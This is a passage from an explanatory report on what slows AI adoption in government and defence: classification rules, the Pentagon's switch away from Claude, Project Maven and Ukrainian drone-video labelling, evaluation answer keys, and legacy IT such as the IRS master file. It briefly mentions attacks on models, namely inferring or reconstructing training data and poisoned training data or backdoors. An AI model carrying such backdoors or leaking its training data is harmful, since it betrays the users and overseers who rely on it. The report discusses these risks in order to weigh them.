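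Training is different, because it changes the weights. A model trained on intelligence reports may reproduce parts of them, and nobody can reliably list which parts it has retained. According to *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the defence contractor Everforth ECS, an attacker who can only ask the model questions may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and one who has the weights can sometimes reconstruct the data. Everforth ECS sells services in this area, but the weakness is real, and it is why a model trained on secret data inherits the data's classification. The whole model must stay on the secret network even if it contains only a trace of one report.

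The higher marking doesn't solve the need-to-know problem. If every analyst used one model trained on all of an agency's files, an analyst working on Iraq could ask it about China. An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but each model would then miss the connections between compartments that were a reason to train on everything.

The Pentagon nevertheless wants to train AI models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report that cited a defence official. Companies would train a copy of a model in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained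 models performed. The department doesn't seem to have announced whether training on classified data has started.

Training probably matters most for data that general models were rarely trained on, such as sonar recordings or radar signatures. For written reports, retrieval may be good enough, and it makes switching models easier. When a better commercial model comes out, an agency that uses retrieval can connect the new model to the same library. An agency that trained its own secret version would have to repeat the training or keep using the old model.

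### How quickly models arrived in 2026

In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, which also tightened the rules on sharing data, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to work with vendors so that the latest models reach users within 30 days of public release. This was to be a main criterion for future model purchases. The strategy listed authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

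The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, shows how far practice was from that target. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A dispute over Claude's terms of use kept it off the platform.

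*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved "after months of security testing". The platform handles no classified information. Both new products had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud security grade for sensitive unclassified data. Months of testing at that level suggest that much of the delay comes from security approval in general and would exist even without classified data.

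Testing took only part of the nine months, because the companies also had to negotiate contracts and build military versions of their products. Adding a new supplier is probably much slower than updating a model from a supplier already on the platform, because by then the host already has approval. Hegseth's 30 days may therefore be realistic for updates. He ordered the CDAO to measure how fast it deploys models and report monthly to the department's deputy head, but the department doesn't seem to have published the figures.

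A model on government systems can also lack features of the public version. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, and blamed the lack of agents, an API and a connection to the inbox. That is one person's estimate, and the limits may have varied between users, since Pentagon staff were already teaching sailors to build agents in July.

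### Replacing Claude

Until early 2026 Claude was one of the few language models approved for classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August, but a second case was still open in another court, and the Pentagon continued the removal.

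On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to find and choose targets, had moved "months ago". He said users there had tried newer versions of ChatGPT, which they liked much better than Claude, and Grok, which they found faster.

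If Michael's account is right, models from OpenAI or xAI were probably doing secret targeting work before either company's chatbot reached the unclassified platform. Adoption would normally be slower on the more secret network, but Palantir's platform was already approved and running there, and an order from top leadership had made the change urgent. Both factors seem to have mattered more than the level of secrecy.

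The quick change at Maven also shows how replaceable a language model is once the data connections exist. Engineers could leave alone Maven's existing feeds from military sensors, its links to other databases and its controls on who sees what. They had to install and assess the new models, rewrite the instructions that had suited Claude, test the results and retrain users. This took months, whereas Project Maven, which produced the system, began in 2017.

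There are reasons to be cautious about the 90%. Michael was defending the department's decision, and didn't say whether the figure counted systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% may well be the hardest part. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) still thought it unclear in late October whether the department had found an adequate replacement. But the reports of difficulty they cited were from March, when the move had barely begun.

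Their stronger point is about Palantir, which owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military. Replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the connections that made Claude easy to replace. Michael's remedy of having several models to choose from doesn't address this dependence.

### Moving data down a level

Having AI on every network would reduce the harm that classification does to integrated systems, because files can move up to more highly classified networks. A model on the secret network can work with both secret data and copies of unclassified data. The Pentagon plans to offer models at all classification levels, but in April an official declined to give German a timetable. Even once those models are available, people who can't log on to the network, such as an uncleared mechanic or an allied officer, will have to wait for someone to release the results.

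*Over-classification*, marking information as more secret than it needs to be, makes this wait longer and more common. Analysts may be punished for marking a report too low but rarely face any consequence for marking it too high. No reliable count of over-classified documents exists. Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classification decisions were over-classifications, but that was an impression and is now very old. The Air Force notice of August 2026 described high error rates and frequent over-classification without giving figures for either. It put the backlog of paper records at about 140 million pages.

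On 5 October 2026 the Pentagon's deputy head, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI in classification. In a memorandum that Drew Lawrence reviewed, Feinberg blamed current procedures for wrong markings and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". The department has six months to start a small deployment of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment. If it works, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions.

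Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) had already shown that software can learn some of what officials treat as secret. They applied machine learning to nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, the messages sent between embassies and Washington. Cables about negotiations or military operations, and those between senior officials, were among the more likely to be classified.

### The State Department's cables

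The State Department has the best-documented results from real use. Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless a reviewer finds grounds to exempt them. The American Historical Association put the department's yearly review at over 100,000 cables and expected it to exceed 650,000 by 2030 as more cables reach that age.

In October 2022 the department began a three-month trial. It trained a model on human reviewers' decisions on confidential and secret cables from 1995 and 1996, then ran it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The model marked cables for release or withholding when its confidence was high and left the rest for people to read. Government Executive (2023) reported that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96% of the time and that it cut the number of cables needing manual review by up to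 63%. According to Federal News Network, the tool cost about $400,000, and some of the mismatches came from faulty data.

The department then used the model on the 1998 cables, but at first the model made confident predictions for only 61% of them. A check of a random sample found less agreement than expected, which staff traced to a misreading of the declassification guidance. They corrected the error and retrained the model. According to figures hosted by the National Academies, people read only 20% of the cables in the end, and reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the model's releases in a second check of 2,037 cables. By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

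The 99.5% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because almost all cables that old are harmless. Of every 100 cables from 1998, the software released about 80, and people released 18 and withheld two. A rule that released everything would have been right about 98% of the time. If reviewers would have withheld the 0.5% of the software's releases they disagreed with, about 0.4 of its 80 should have stayed secret, compared with the two that people caught. The software would then have missed about one in six of the sensitive cables. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower, and human reviewers also miss things. Still, security depends on how many sensitive cables are released, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that.

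The trial also had unusually good data. Cables have a uniform format, while emails and their attachments are much less orderly. The cables were already electronic, and years of past decisions supplied the labels. The department listed "AI data readiness is critical" among its lessons.

Old cables are a poor guide to the data that military AI needs most. After twenty-five years, most of the danger in releasing them had passed, and the law already favoured release. A surveillance report from last week is still sensitive enough that a mistake with it could get someone killed, and there may be few labelled decisions about similar reports.

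### What the delay buys

Defenders of the slow process argue that nobody can take back a leaked secret. If approval takes three months too long, the military loses three months, but if a flawed system exposes a source's identity, the source may die and others will refuse to help. Because the second mistake is so much worse, it can be right to wait even if most delays turn out to have been unnecessary.

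AI also strengthens the case for need to know. A spy with ordinary access can steal only the files within reach, but a spy with access to a model trained on everything could ask it about the rest. Models can also arrive with hidden faults. The Pentagon's guide warns of poisoned training data and of back doors, deliberate weaknesses that let an attacker in later. It is much better to find these before a model reaches a classified network.

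But a delay improves security only if someone is checking something during it. Repeating tests that another office has already done adds little, and the Pentagon already encourages offices to accept each other's evidence. There is no public figure for how much of the usual wait is checking and how much is queueing. The change of suppliers on classified networks could help to settle this. If the new models went through the usual tests, much of the earlier delay was avoidable, but if officials skipped some of the tests, the Pentagon gained speed by accepting risks that it hasn't described.

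The argument for delay is weakest where information is over-classified. Protecting harmless documents distracts the people who guard dangerous ones and keeps useful information from allies. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Drew Lawrence that most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to be a serious worry.

Wallin also warned that faster declassification could let an adversary piece together a secret from separate releases. This is the problem behind classification by compilation, and automation could make it worse. Software that reviews one document at a time could assess each one correctly and still release a set that reveals the secret. To prevent that, it would have to compare each new release with everything already public, which is much harder than the task the State Department tested.

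## Labels: data without the right answers attached

The State Department could train its declassification software because reviewers had spent years recording a decision on each old cable. Drone video has no such record. A file can hold millions of frames of a road without any labels showing which pixels are a truck. Someone has to add those labels, even if the video is already on an approved network and its owner is willing to share it.

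### Teaching a detector to find a truck

In *supervised learning*, a program learns from examples that include the right answer. For the model that predicts truck breakdowns, the answer was a column recording whether a part had failed. For an image detector, the answer is a set of boxes. A person draws a box around every object of interest in a frame and picks its class, such as "truck" or "building", from a fixed list.

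The detector then predicts where the objects are, and software scores the prediction against the person's boxes. A common score is *intersection over union*, the area that a predicted box and the person's box share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. The software adjusts the detector's internal numbers to improve the score, then repeats this with the next frame. Any truck the person forgot to mark counts as background, so careless labelling trains the detector to miss trucks.

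After enough rounds, the detector can find trucks in new frames, provided those frames resemble the ones people marked. This takes many examples because a detector has to cope with different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects, as the analyst Gregory Allen explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). Suppose it must handle five altitudes, eight angles, four kinds of light and three kinds of terrain, which makes 480 combinations. With 20 examples of each combination, one class of object needs 9,600 examples, and 38 classes need about 365,000. All of these numbers except the 38 are invented, and a good detector can fill some gaps between conditions, but the example shows how quickly the work grows.

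As another illustration, suppose 1 million images contain 20 objects each, and marking an object takes 10 seconds. Labelling them all would take about 55,600 hours, or 28 person-years. That would overwhelm a small office, but 200 people could finish in seven weeks, and at $30 an hour the work would cost about $1.7 million, which the Pentagon can afford. The job gets much harder when the labellers need security clearances, or when they must be able to tell one armoured vehicle from another in a blurred frame.

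### Project Maven's first labels

The Pentagon faced this problem on a large scale in 2017. On 26 April its deputy head, Robert Work, signed the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), which created a team to apply AI to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team's first listed task was to organise "a data-labeling effort", followed by finding computers and connecting the algorithms to existing systems. At the time, according to Allen, a group of analysts working around the clock could examine only a fraction of one drone's output, and nobody looked at most of the rest.

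Several groups did the labelling. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, described the plan that summer in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Government analysts and engineers were sorting and cleaning the video, which Cukor considered "inherently governmental" work. A data-labelling company was to provide services on the unclassified and classified networks so that the department's own staff could label the objects. The team started with 38 classes of object.

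Google, which was developing some of Maven's software, used a very different workforce. In October 2017 it sent raw images to CrowdFlower, a company that divided labeling into tiny tasks for people online, The Intercept (2019) reported from leaked emails. The images came from wide-area cameras, which film a large area at once. A CrowdFlower account executive confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Results began to improve within a month as engineers wrote better instructions. After its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract.

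By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets, and the team hoped to reach 1 million by the end of January. While labelling continued, developers trained early versions on the labels they had and gave those versions to analysts to criticise. The first algorithms reached analysts working on real missions in early December, a little over seven months after Work's memorandum. A week into those trials the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

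Maven suggests that labelling delays a well-supported project by months rather than years. But Maven had advantages most offices lack. Its budget was about $70 million, it reported directly to the department's deputy head, and its advisers had told the department to choose a problem with plenty of data where an occasional mistake would not be disastrous. A detector that is 80% accurate can still save time for an analyst who checks every result, but it would be dangerous if nobody checked.

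### What the $708 million contract covers

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, now runs Maven's detection programme. On 30 September 2024 NGA (2024) announced Sequoia, its largest labelling effort so far, which could cost up to $708 million over as many as seven years. NGA only asked companies for proposals that year, although people often describe Sequoia as a 2024 contract.

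The start-up Enabled Intelligence won the contract in September 2025 and confirmed the award in November, after a government shutdown, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The contract runs for three years, with an option for four more. Agencies place orders as they need them, so $708 million is the most they can spend, and actual spending may be lower.

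The contract mainly covers labels for software that finds, tracks and classifies objects in images, including Maven's. It also covers labels for software that processes text and for models that automate office work. Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* reported that the winner would label the data manually. Enabled Intelligence had opened in 2020 specifically to label sensitive and classified data, and NGA posted the full request for proposals on a classified website. The agency was presumably looking partly for workers who were allowed to see the images.

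If cleared labellers cost $100 an hour, which is a guess, the full ceiling would pay for about 7 million hours, more than 100 times the labour in the million-image example. The ceiling may be so high partly because labelling has to continue as conditions change. A detector trained on desert roads needs new labelled examples when the military starts watching a forest or a harbour, or when an opponent buys a different truck.

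### Why Maven's users grew faster than its labels

The name Maven now also refers to the Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir supplies. It displays the detectors' findings alongside satellite images, troop records and logistics data. It has a separate budget, and most of the recent figures are for the platform rather than the detection software.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
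| December 2017 | Over 150,000 images | Hand-labelled training data |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | Ceiling of Palantir's contract |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 people | Users of the platform |
| 22 September 2026 | Over 100,000 people | Users of the platform |
| 1 October 2026 | All authorised staff in the units covered | Marine Corps entitlement to accounts |

The user figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, whom Harper (2026) quotes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. That figure measures pace and doesn't show how often the detectors were right. Vincent (2026) reports the Marine Corps entitlement in *Marine Corps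 moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system.

Maven's user base doubled in less than nine months, and there is no sign that this required twice as many labels. Once a detector works, another user needs only an account. The move to other language models on the platform needed no new bounding-box labels either. Labels are needed to build a detector or adapt it to new conditions, but they have little effect on how quickly a finished one spreads.

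The problem that Maven was set up to solve still exists. In late August 2026, intelligence officials said the department could collect data faster than it could turn it into usable intelligence (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*). This doesn't show that Maven failed, because collection has also grown since 2017. Stanley named a different weakness, saying the department was good at tactical uses but not at connecting supply and logistics data, a problem that comes mostly from silos and old systems.

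### Ukraine's video

Ukraine would probably have found a way to skip labelling if enough pressure made that possible. It has been fighting a full-scale war since February 2022, and Russia jams the radio links that Ukrainian drones depend on. A drone that can recognise its own target can keep going when the link fails.

In 2022 a Ukrainian team built OCHI, a system that showed commanders the video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. The team then realised that the video was a useful record of the war and began to store it. By December 2024 OCHI held 2 million hours of video and was adding five or six terabytes a day, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

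Only a tiny part of this kind of footage is labelled. The best-documented labelled collection is Avengers Labs, developed by the team behind Ukraine's DELTA battle-management system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in August 2026 that the collection had 5 million annotated frames (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). OCHI's two million hours of video, sampled at one frame per second, would yield 7.2 billion frames, more than a thousand times as many. The comparison is rough because Avengers draws mostly on DELTA, not OCHI.

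The ministry does not seem to have published how people made those 5 million annotations. A Ukrainian company, Label Your Data, says its staff marked up drone video by hand in 2022 and 2023 to train software that corrects artillery fire. DELTA may now offer a way to label video with less work. According to the Modern War Institute, DELTA's software scans live video for vehicles and equipment, and a person checks each finding before it appears on the shared map. Each check could serve as a label if someone stored it with the frame, but it is unclear whether Ukraine does this.

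People who build the drones still complain about labels. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Walrus told Euromaidan Press, in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that raw data was plentiful but it was difficult to get enough properly labelled and cleaned data. Walrus said that preparing this data and training the model were the slowest and most expensive parts of the work, and that good labels were far more important than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works in Ukraine, put more weight on volume and credited the company's results partly to training on "millions" of videos. Ukraine's footage is also scattered across units and databases, although analysts think the country is well ahead of Russia in organising its data.

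In 2026 the Ukrainian government made the labelled data a shared resource. In January it launched the Dataroom, a secure environment built with Palantir where Ukrainian companies can train and check their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 companies were using it (Hubina 2026, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*). In March the government opened battlefield data to allied governments and firms. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters 2026) put that collection at more than 2 million hours, the same total OCHI reported in 2024, so the number may be out of date.

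Avengers Labs opened to Ukrainian companies in August, and Britain became the first foreign government to get access. By late September the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of new footage to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Companies cannot download the data and must bring their models to it. According to Janes, one of the first British projects aims to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors, and another aims to design low-power AI chips.

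This arrangement saves each company from paying to label the same tank again. The ministry argues that a private company could hardly build a comparable data set, and although it is promoting its own product, that is probably true. But building the data set took about four and a half years of full-scale war.

Labelled footage is also for sale. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the company with the NGA contract, offered more than half a million hours of labelled Ukrainian drone video to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. It would not say where the footage came from, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026). The size of the collection is reason for some scepticism about its labelling. At one frame per second it would contain 1.8 billion frames, and making a single ten-second mark on each would take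 5 million hours, so most frames must either have no boxes or have boxes drawn by software.

### Starting from a model that has already learned to see

Ukrainian companies got AI-guided drones into use by late 2024 without labelling all their training data from scratch. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that most of the algorithms that steer their drones in the final approach to a target come from free, open-source models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the companies retrained those models on classified battle data, often for one type of drone on one part of the front.

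A model can learn a great deal from images that nobody has labelled. In *self-supervised learning*, software creates training exercises from raw data, for example by hiding part of an image and training the model to fill it in. To do this well, the model has to pick up regularities such as edges, shadows and the way wheels sit under a vehicle. Engineers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a small labelled set. These labelled examples only have to connect the name "truck" to patterns the model can already distinguish, so it may need far fewer of them.

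CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms deliberately train small models on small data sets, partly because cheap drones carry cheap chips. Small models are also quick to retrain when conditions at the front change. Some firms collect their own examples in combat or from social media, and the military can select relevant portions of its larger collection for them.

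The number of labels that pre-training saves is harder to establish. The right experiment would train the same model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels and compare the results on the same test, but no military seems to have published such an experiment for drone video. The closest result is Seale's on the Army's maintenance logs, where people had to label only about a tenth by hand. But those logs are short texts, and the result does not show how much more accurate the software would have been with more hand-labelling.

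Meta reported in August 2025 that DINOv3, a model it had trained without labels on satellite and aerial images, estimated tree heights in part of Kenya with an average error of 1.2 metres. The error for its predecessor, which had learned from ordinary pictures, was 4.1 metres. Some of the gain may have come from other improvements to the model. But if even part of it came from the change in training images, the kind of unlabelled data matters a lot, and armed forces have enormous amounts of the right kind.

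Software can also do part of the labelling. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the 20 million objects in the earlier illustration, and a person needs two seconds to confirm each box. Confirming 14 million boxes takes about 7,800 hours, and drawing the missing 6 million by hand takes about 16,700. The total is about 24,400 hours, less than half of the original 55,600, although this leaves out the time people spend searching for missed objects and rejecting false boxes.

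Confirming the software's boxes is quick, but searching for objects the software missed is slow, so a tired labeller will skip the search. The 6 million missed objects then go into the training set as background, and the next detector learns to miss the same things, which are likely to be small, distant or camouflaged. Machine labelling works best when people use the time it saves to check the frames where the software performs worst.

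Civilian agencies often get labels without extra labelling work, because officials record decisions as part of their jobs, but these labels are incomplete. A tax office knows the right answer only for returns it has audited, and auditors choose returns that already look suspicious. A model trained on those cases may learn little about kinds of fraud that auditors never think to look for. Large language models avoid some of these problems, since they often need no labelled examples.

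### Rare targets and unfamiliar sensors

Pre-training helps least with things that hardly appear in the data. If a new type of air-defence vehicle appears in one frame in 10,000, a labeller who wants 500 examples has to look through about 5 million frames. Software can shorten the search by looking for frames similar to one known example, but it can't find pictures that no camera has taken. An enemy also has good reason to hide its most important equipment, so the most important targets will often have the fewest examples.

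Images from some sensors are just as difficult to label. Thermal images, sonar and *synthetic aperture radar*, which builds a picture from radio echoes, are much less common online than photographs. In a radar image, a truck can appear as a few bright points with no visible outline. An ordinary online worker who could draw a box around a truck in a photograph would be of little use here, and a model trained on photographs starts with less of an advantage. Another National Guard developer, Jack, told Euromaidan Press that tracking a target by its heat at night and tracking it by camera in daylight each need their own training and evaluation.

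Unusual sensors therefore probably account for much of the continuing demand for human labels. Enabled Intelligence's library includes radar, infrared and foreign-language audio, and Ukraine's Dataroom includes thermal images of aircraft and drones.

Even a complete set of secret labels is useless without secure computers to train on. Harper reported that Mazol, at a conference in September, called secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres under the name "AI Arsenal". Mazol had an interest in stressing the shortage while the request was before Congress, but the restriction comes from the classification rules.

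### Answer keys

Even a model that needed no labelled training data would need labelled data for testing, because otherwise nobody could tell how often it was wrong.

The Ukrainian ministry says that its software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This figure seems to be *recall*, the share of real targets that the software finds. If a test video contains 1,000 real targets and the software draws 900 boxes, 700 of them on a target, its recall is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Its *precision*, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 700 out of 900, or about 78%. A detector could achieve perfect recall by drawing boxes everywhere, so the ministry's figure means little without the precision, which the ministry did not give.

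Measuring recall also requires knowing that there were 1,000 targets. Someone has to go through the video and mark them all, including those the software missed. If people missed some too, the true recall is lower than the measured one. In practice, then, 70% of all enemy targets means 70% of those that people found.

An answer key doesn't need to be huge for a single question. To measure a detection rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

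*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

marked targets. For a rate near 70% and a margin of three percentage points, that is about 900. But the result holds only for the conditions of the test. Measuring each of Maven's original 38 classes separately, by day and night and in summer and winter, would take about 137,000 marked objects. Pre-training doesn't reduce this number, because it depends on how precisely the tester wants to know the answer and not on how the model learned.

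The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, and video frames aren't. Nine hundred consecutive frames of one parked tank amount to little more than one example. If testers pick frames at random from the flights used for training, they will test the detector on near-copies of its training data, and the score will be too high. Sound testing needs whole flights that the developers never used, labelled by people who haven't seen the detector's output.

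An office can use an answer key to test any model, which is a large advantage over training labels. If it keeps the key current, it can compare a new release with the old model in hours, which would make Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models much easier to meet safely. When the Pentagon replaced Claude on the Maven platform, the public evidence Michael gave for the new models was users' opinions. The department may well have run proper tests, but it has not published any scores.

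## Legacy systems: data held in obsolete software

An office can have the right answers for millions of past cases but be unable to use them for AI because they are stored in software that other programs can hardly read. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps the authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s.

Old software slows some uses of AI far more than others. Engineers can often copy the data years before anyone replaces the system, and a copy is enough to train a model or search old cases. An agent that has to check today's balance or correct a record needs a live connection to the system.

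### Why other programs can't read the data

Many old systems have no API, because their programmers expected a clerk at a terminal to look up one case at a time. Software can imitate the clerk by reading one screen after another, but this is slow. Copying a million case histories of five screens each, at two seconds a screen, would take nearly four months.

Many old systems also work in *batches*. They collect the day's transactions and update the records overnight, which made sense when computer time was expensive. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review of federal legacy systems, repeats an earlier finding that the IRS can't get a real-time view of a taxpayer's account from the master file. If a taxpayer paid a bill in the morning, an AI agent checking the account that afternoon would still find the debt and could send a demand, even if its reasoning were sound. The delay would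 hardly affect a fraud model trained on several years of returns.

The meaning of the data can be as hard to recover as the data itself. Records in old files are often lines of characters with no column names, and only the program's code shows that, for instance, characters 41 and 42 are the status of the case. If clerks ran out of status codes in 1987 and began using 07 for something else, a model trained on the whole file would treat two different situations as the same one. To learn what the values meant, somebody has to read the program's code or find a colleague who remembers.

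According to the IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old programming languages in its legacy systems, and the employees who know them are eligible to retire. So even a small change, such as adding an export function, may have to wait for one of a handful of programmers.

Security risks can lead agencies to disconnect old systems completely. One agency told GAO that some components of its system could not receive software updates, so officials kept the system off the department's network and the internet. This precaution is reasonable, but it also prevents AI systems from querying the data.

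Obsolete software often runs on new machines. One of the Treasury's tax systems was 51 years old when GAO reviewed it, but its oldest hardware was six months old. Buying better computers therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the code is still old.

### Replace the system, add an interface or copy the data

The most thorough remedy is to write a new system, move the data and all the rules into it, and switch the old one off. It is also the slowest, because tax collection and benefit payments have to continue in the meantime. John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner, compared the work to fixing a plane in flight, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

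Engineers can instead leave the old system running and put an interface in front of it. The interface accepts a request from a modern program, translates it into the old format and sends back the answer. Or engineers can copy the data to a modern database every night or every hour, as the Army did with its 12 years of maintenance and supply transactions.

| Approach | What AI can do afterwards | What remains unsolved |
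|---|---|---|
| Replace the system | Read and change current records | Wrong entries, unless someone corrects them during the move |
| Add an interface | Read records and sometimes submit changes | The old program still does the processing, on its old schedule |
| Copy the data | Train models, search and analyse | The copy is out of date between transfers, and changes to it don't reach the original |

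A model that predicts truck breakdowns would need only a copy of the legacy system's data for training, but an agent that orders the spare parts needs either an interface to that system that accepts orders or a new system.

### The tax agency's master file

The IRS has tried all three approaches on the master file. Congress set up a special account for modernising the agency's technology in fiscal year 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program*. Officials intended one of the early projects, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), to replace the master file. The IRS abandoned that plan in 2009, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. The successor project, CADE 2, put taxpayer data into modern storage, but the master file remained the official record.

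The IRS also set out to convert the master file's code into Java, which many programmers know, from COBOL, a business language from 1959, and Assembly, which consists of instructions for one type of processor. Funding and priorities kept changing. GAO's 2023 audit *Information Technology* reported that the IRS had suspended six projects, two of them essential to replacing the master file. In 2022, Congress had given the agency $80 billion to spend over several years, but it later took back $20 billion.

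By May 2024 the IRS was testing the converted code. That September it decided to keep the old code as the official system for the next tax season, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024). Even before the switch, analysts could use the newer system's data, which was more timely and more standardised. A separate layer of software let employees read and write the old files without special training.

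The IRS reports that parts of the new engine have run in production since mid-2025. In January 2026 the agency finished three APIs that give other programs fast access to taxpayer data held in CADE 2. It also introduced a store for transactions awaiting posting to the master file, which tracks each one and later marks it as "posted" or "unpostable". A modern program can submit a change to a taxpayer's account, but the old system still accepts or rejects it.

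The IRS's Return Review Program uses machine learning to look for suspicious refund claims and is the agency's main defence against identity theft in individual returns. The program combines data from several sources and does not require the master file's code to be modernised. It has ageing parts of its own, and the IRS plans to move it to a newer database and convert some of its statistical code to Python.

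The master file therefore did not stop AI altogether, but it probably delayed uses that need current data or have to change an account, since the new APIs arrived almost 30 years after Congress first set money aside.

The replacement isn't finished either. GAO doesn't name the systems in its public reports, but National Taxpayers Union suggested that the Treasury system on GAO's 2019 list could be the master file. In early 2025, the Treasury expected to finish work on that system in 2028. If that is the master file, the date looks tight, because the IRS's plan for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 still includes starting work on the runs that finalise accounts. The IRS spent $292 million on managing tax accounts in fiscal year 2025, a category that includes the master file and other systems, and about two-thirds went on development.

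### Where Britain's 28% comes from

The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) that out-of-date technology and poor data were putting the adoption of AI at risk. The committee cited an estimate that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024. It also found that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still lacked money for repairs, according to Computing's *Legacy tech is blocking UK government’s AI plans, says watchdog*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the committee that government data was often of poor quality and locked in old systems, as Computer Weekly's *Public Accounts Committee calls out legacy IT* reported.

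The 28% comes from the government's *State of digital government review*, which put the share at 26% in 2023. The review warned that departments don't measure legacy consistently. The defence, interior and justice ministries keep track of their old systems, but most public bodies have no full register. Among police forces and hospital trusts, the share ranged from 10% to as much as 70%. The two-point rise could therefore be due to better counting as easily as to ageing software.

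DSIT's definition of a legacy system is also broad. It covered any system that the supplier no longer supported, that nobody could update, that had stopped being cost-effective, or that carried unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Questions over size of government's legacy IT estate pose AI adoption issues* (2025). A system can meet this definition and still export its data easily, while a well-supported modern one may have no API. Jason Liggins, who runs a data-centre company part-owned by the government, told a parliamentary committee that officials treat everything outside the public cloud as legacy, however new it is. He was talking about a measure based on electricity use, and his company sells an alternative to the public cloud.

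The government also scored 319 individual systems for risk and put nearly a quarter in the worst category, according to TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*, which summarises work by the think tank Re:State. In May 2026 DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, explained why the government couldn't use these scores to decide which systems to fix first. The data left out hospitals, police and local councils, and nobody had updated it since 2024. A high score also did not reliably show where staff lost the most time to manual workarounds, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The scores are therefore probably a poor guide to where old systems block AI projects.

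So the 28% shows that old software is common in British government, but it can't show how much AI that software blocks.

### The government's response

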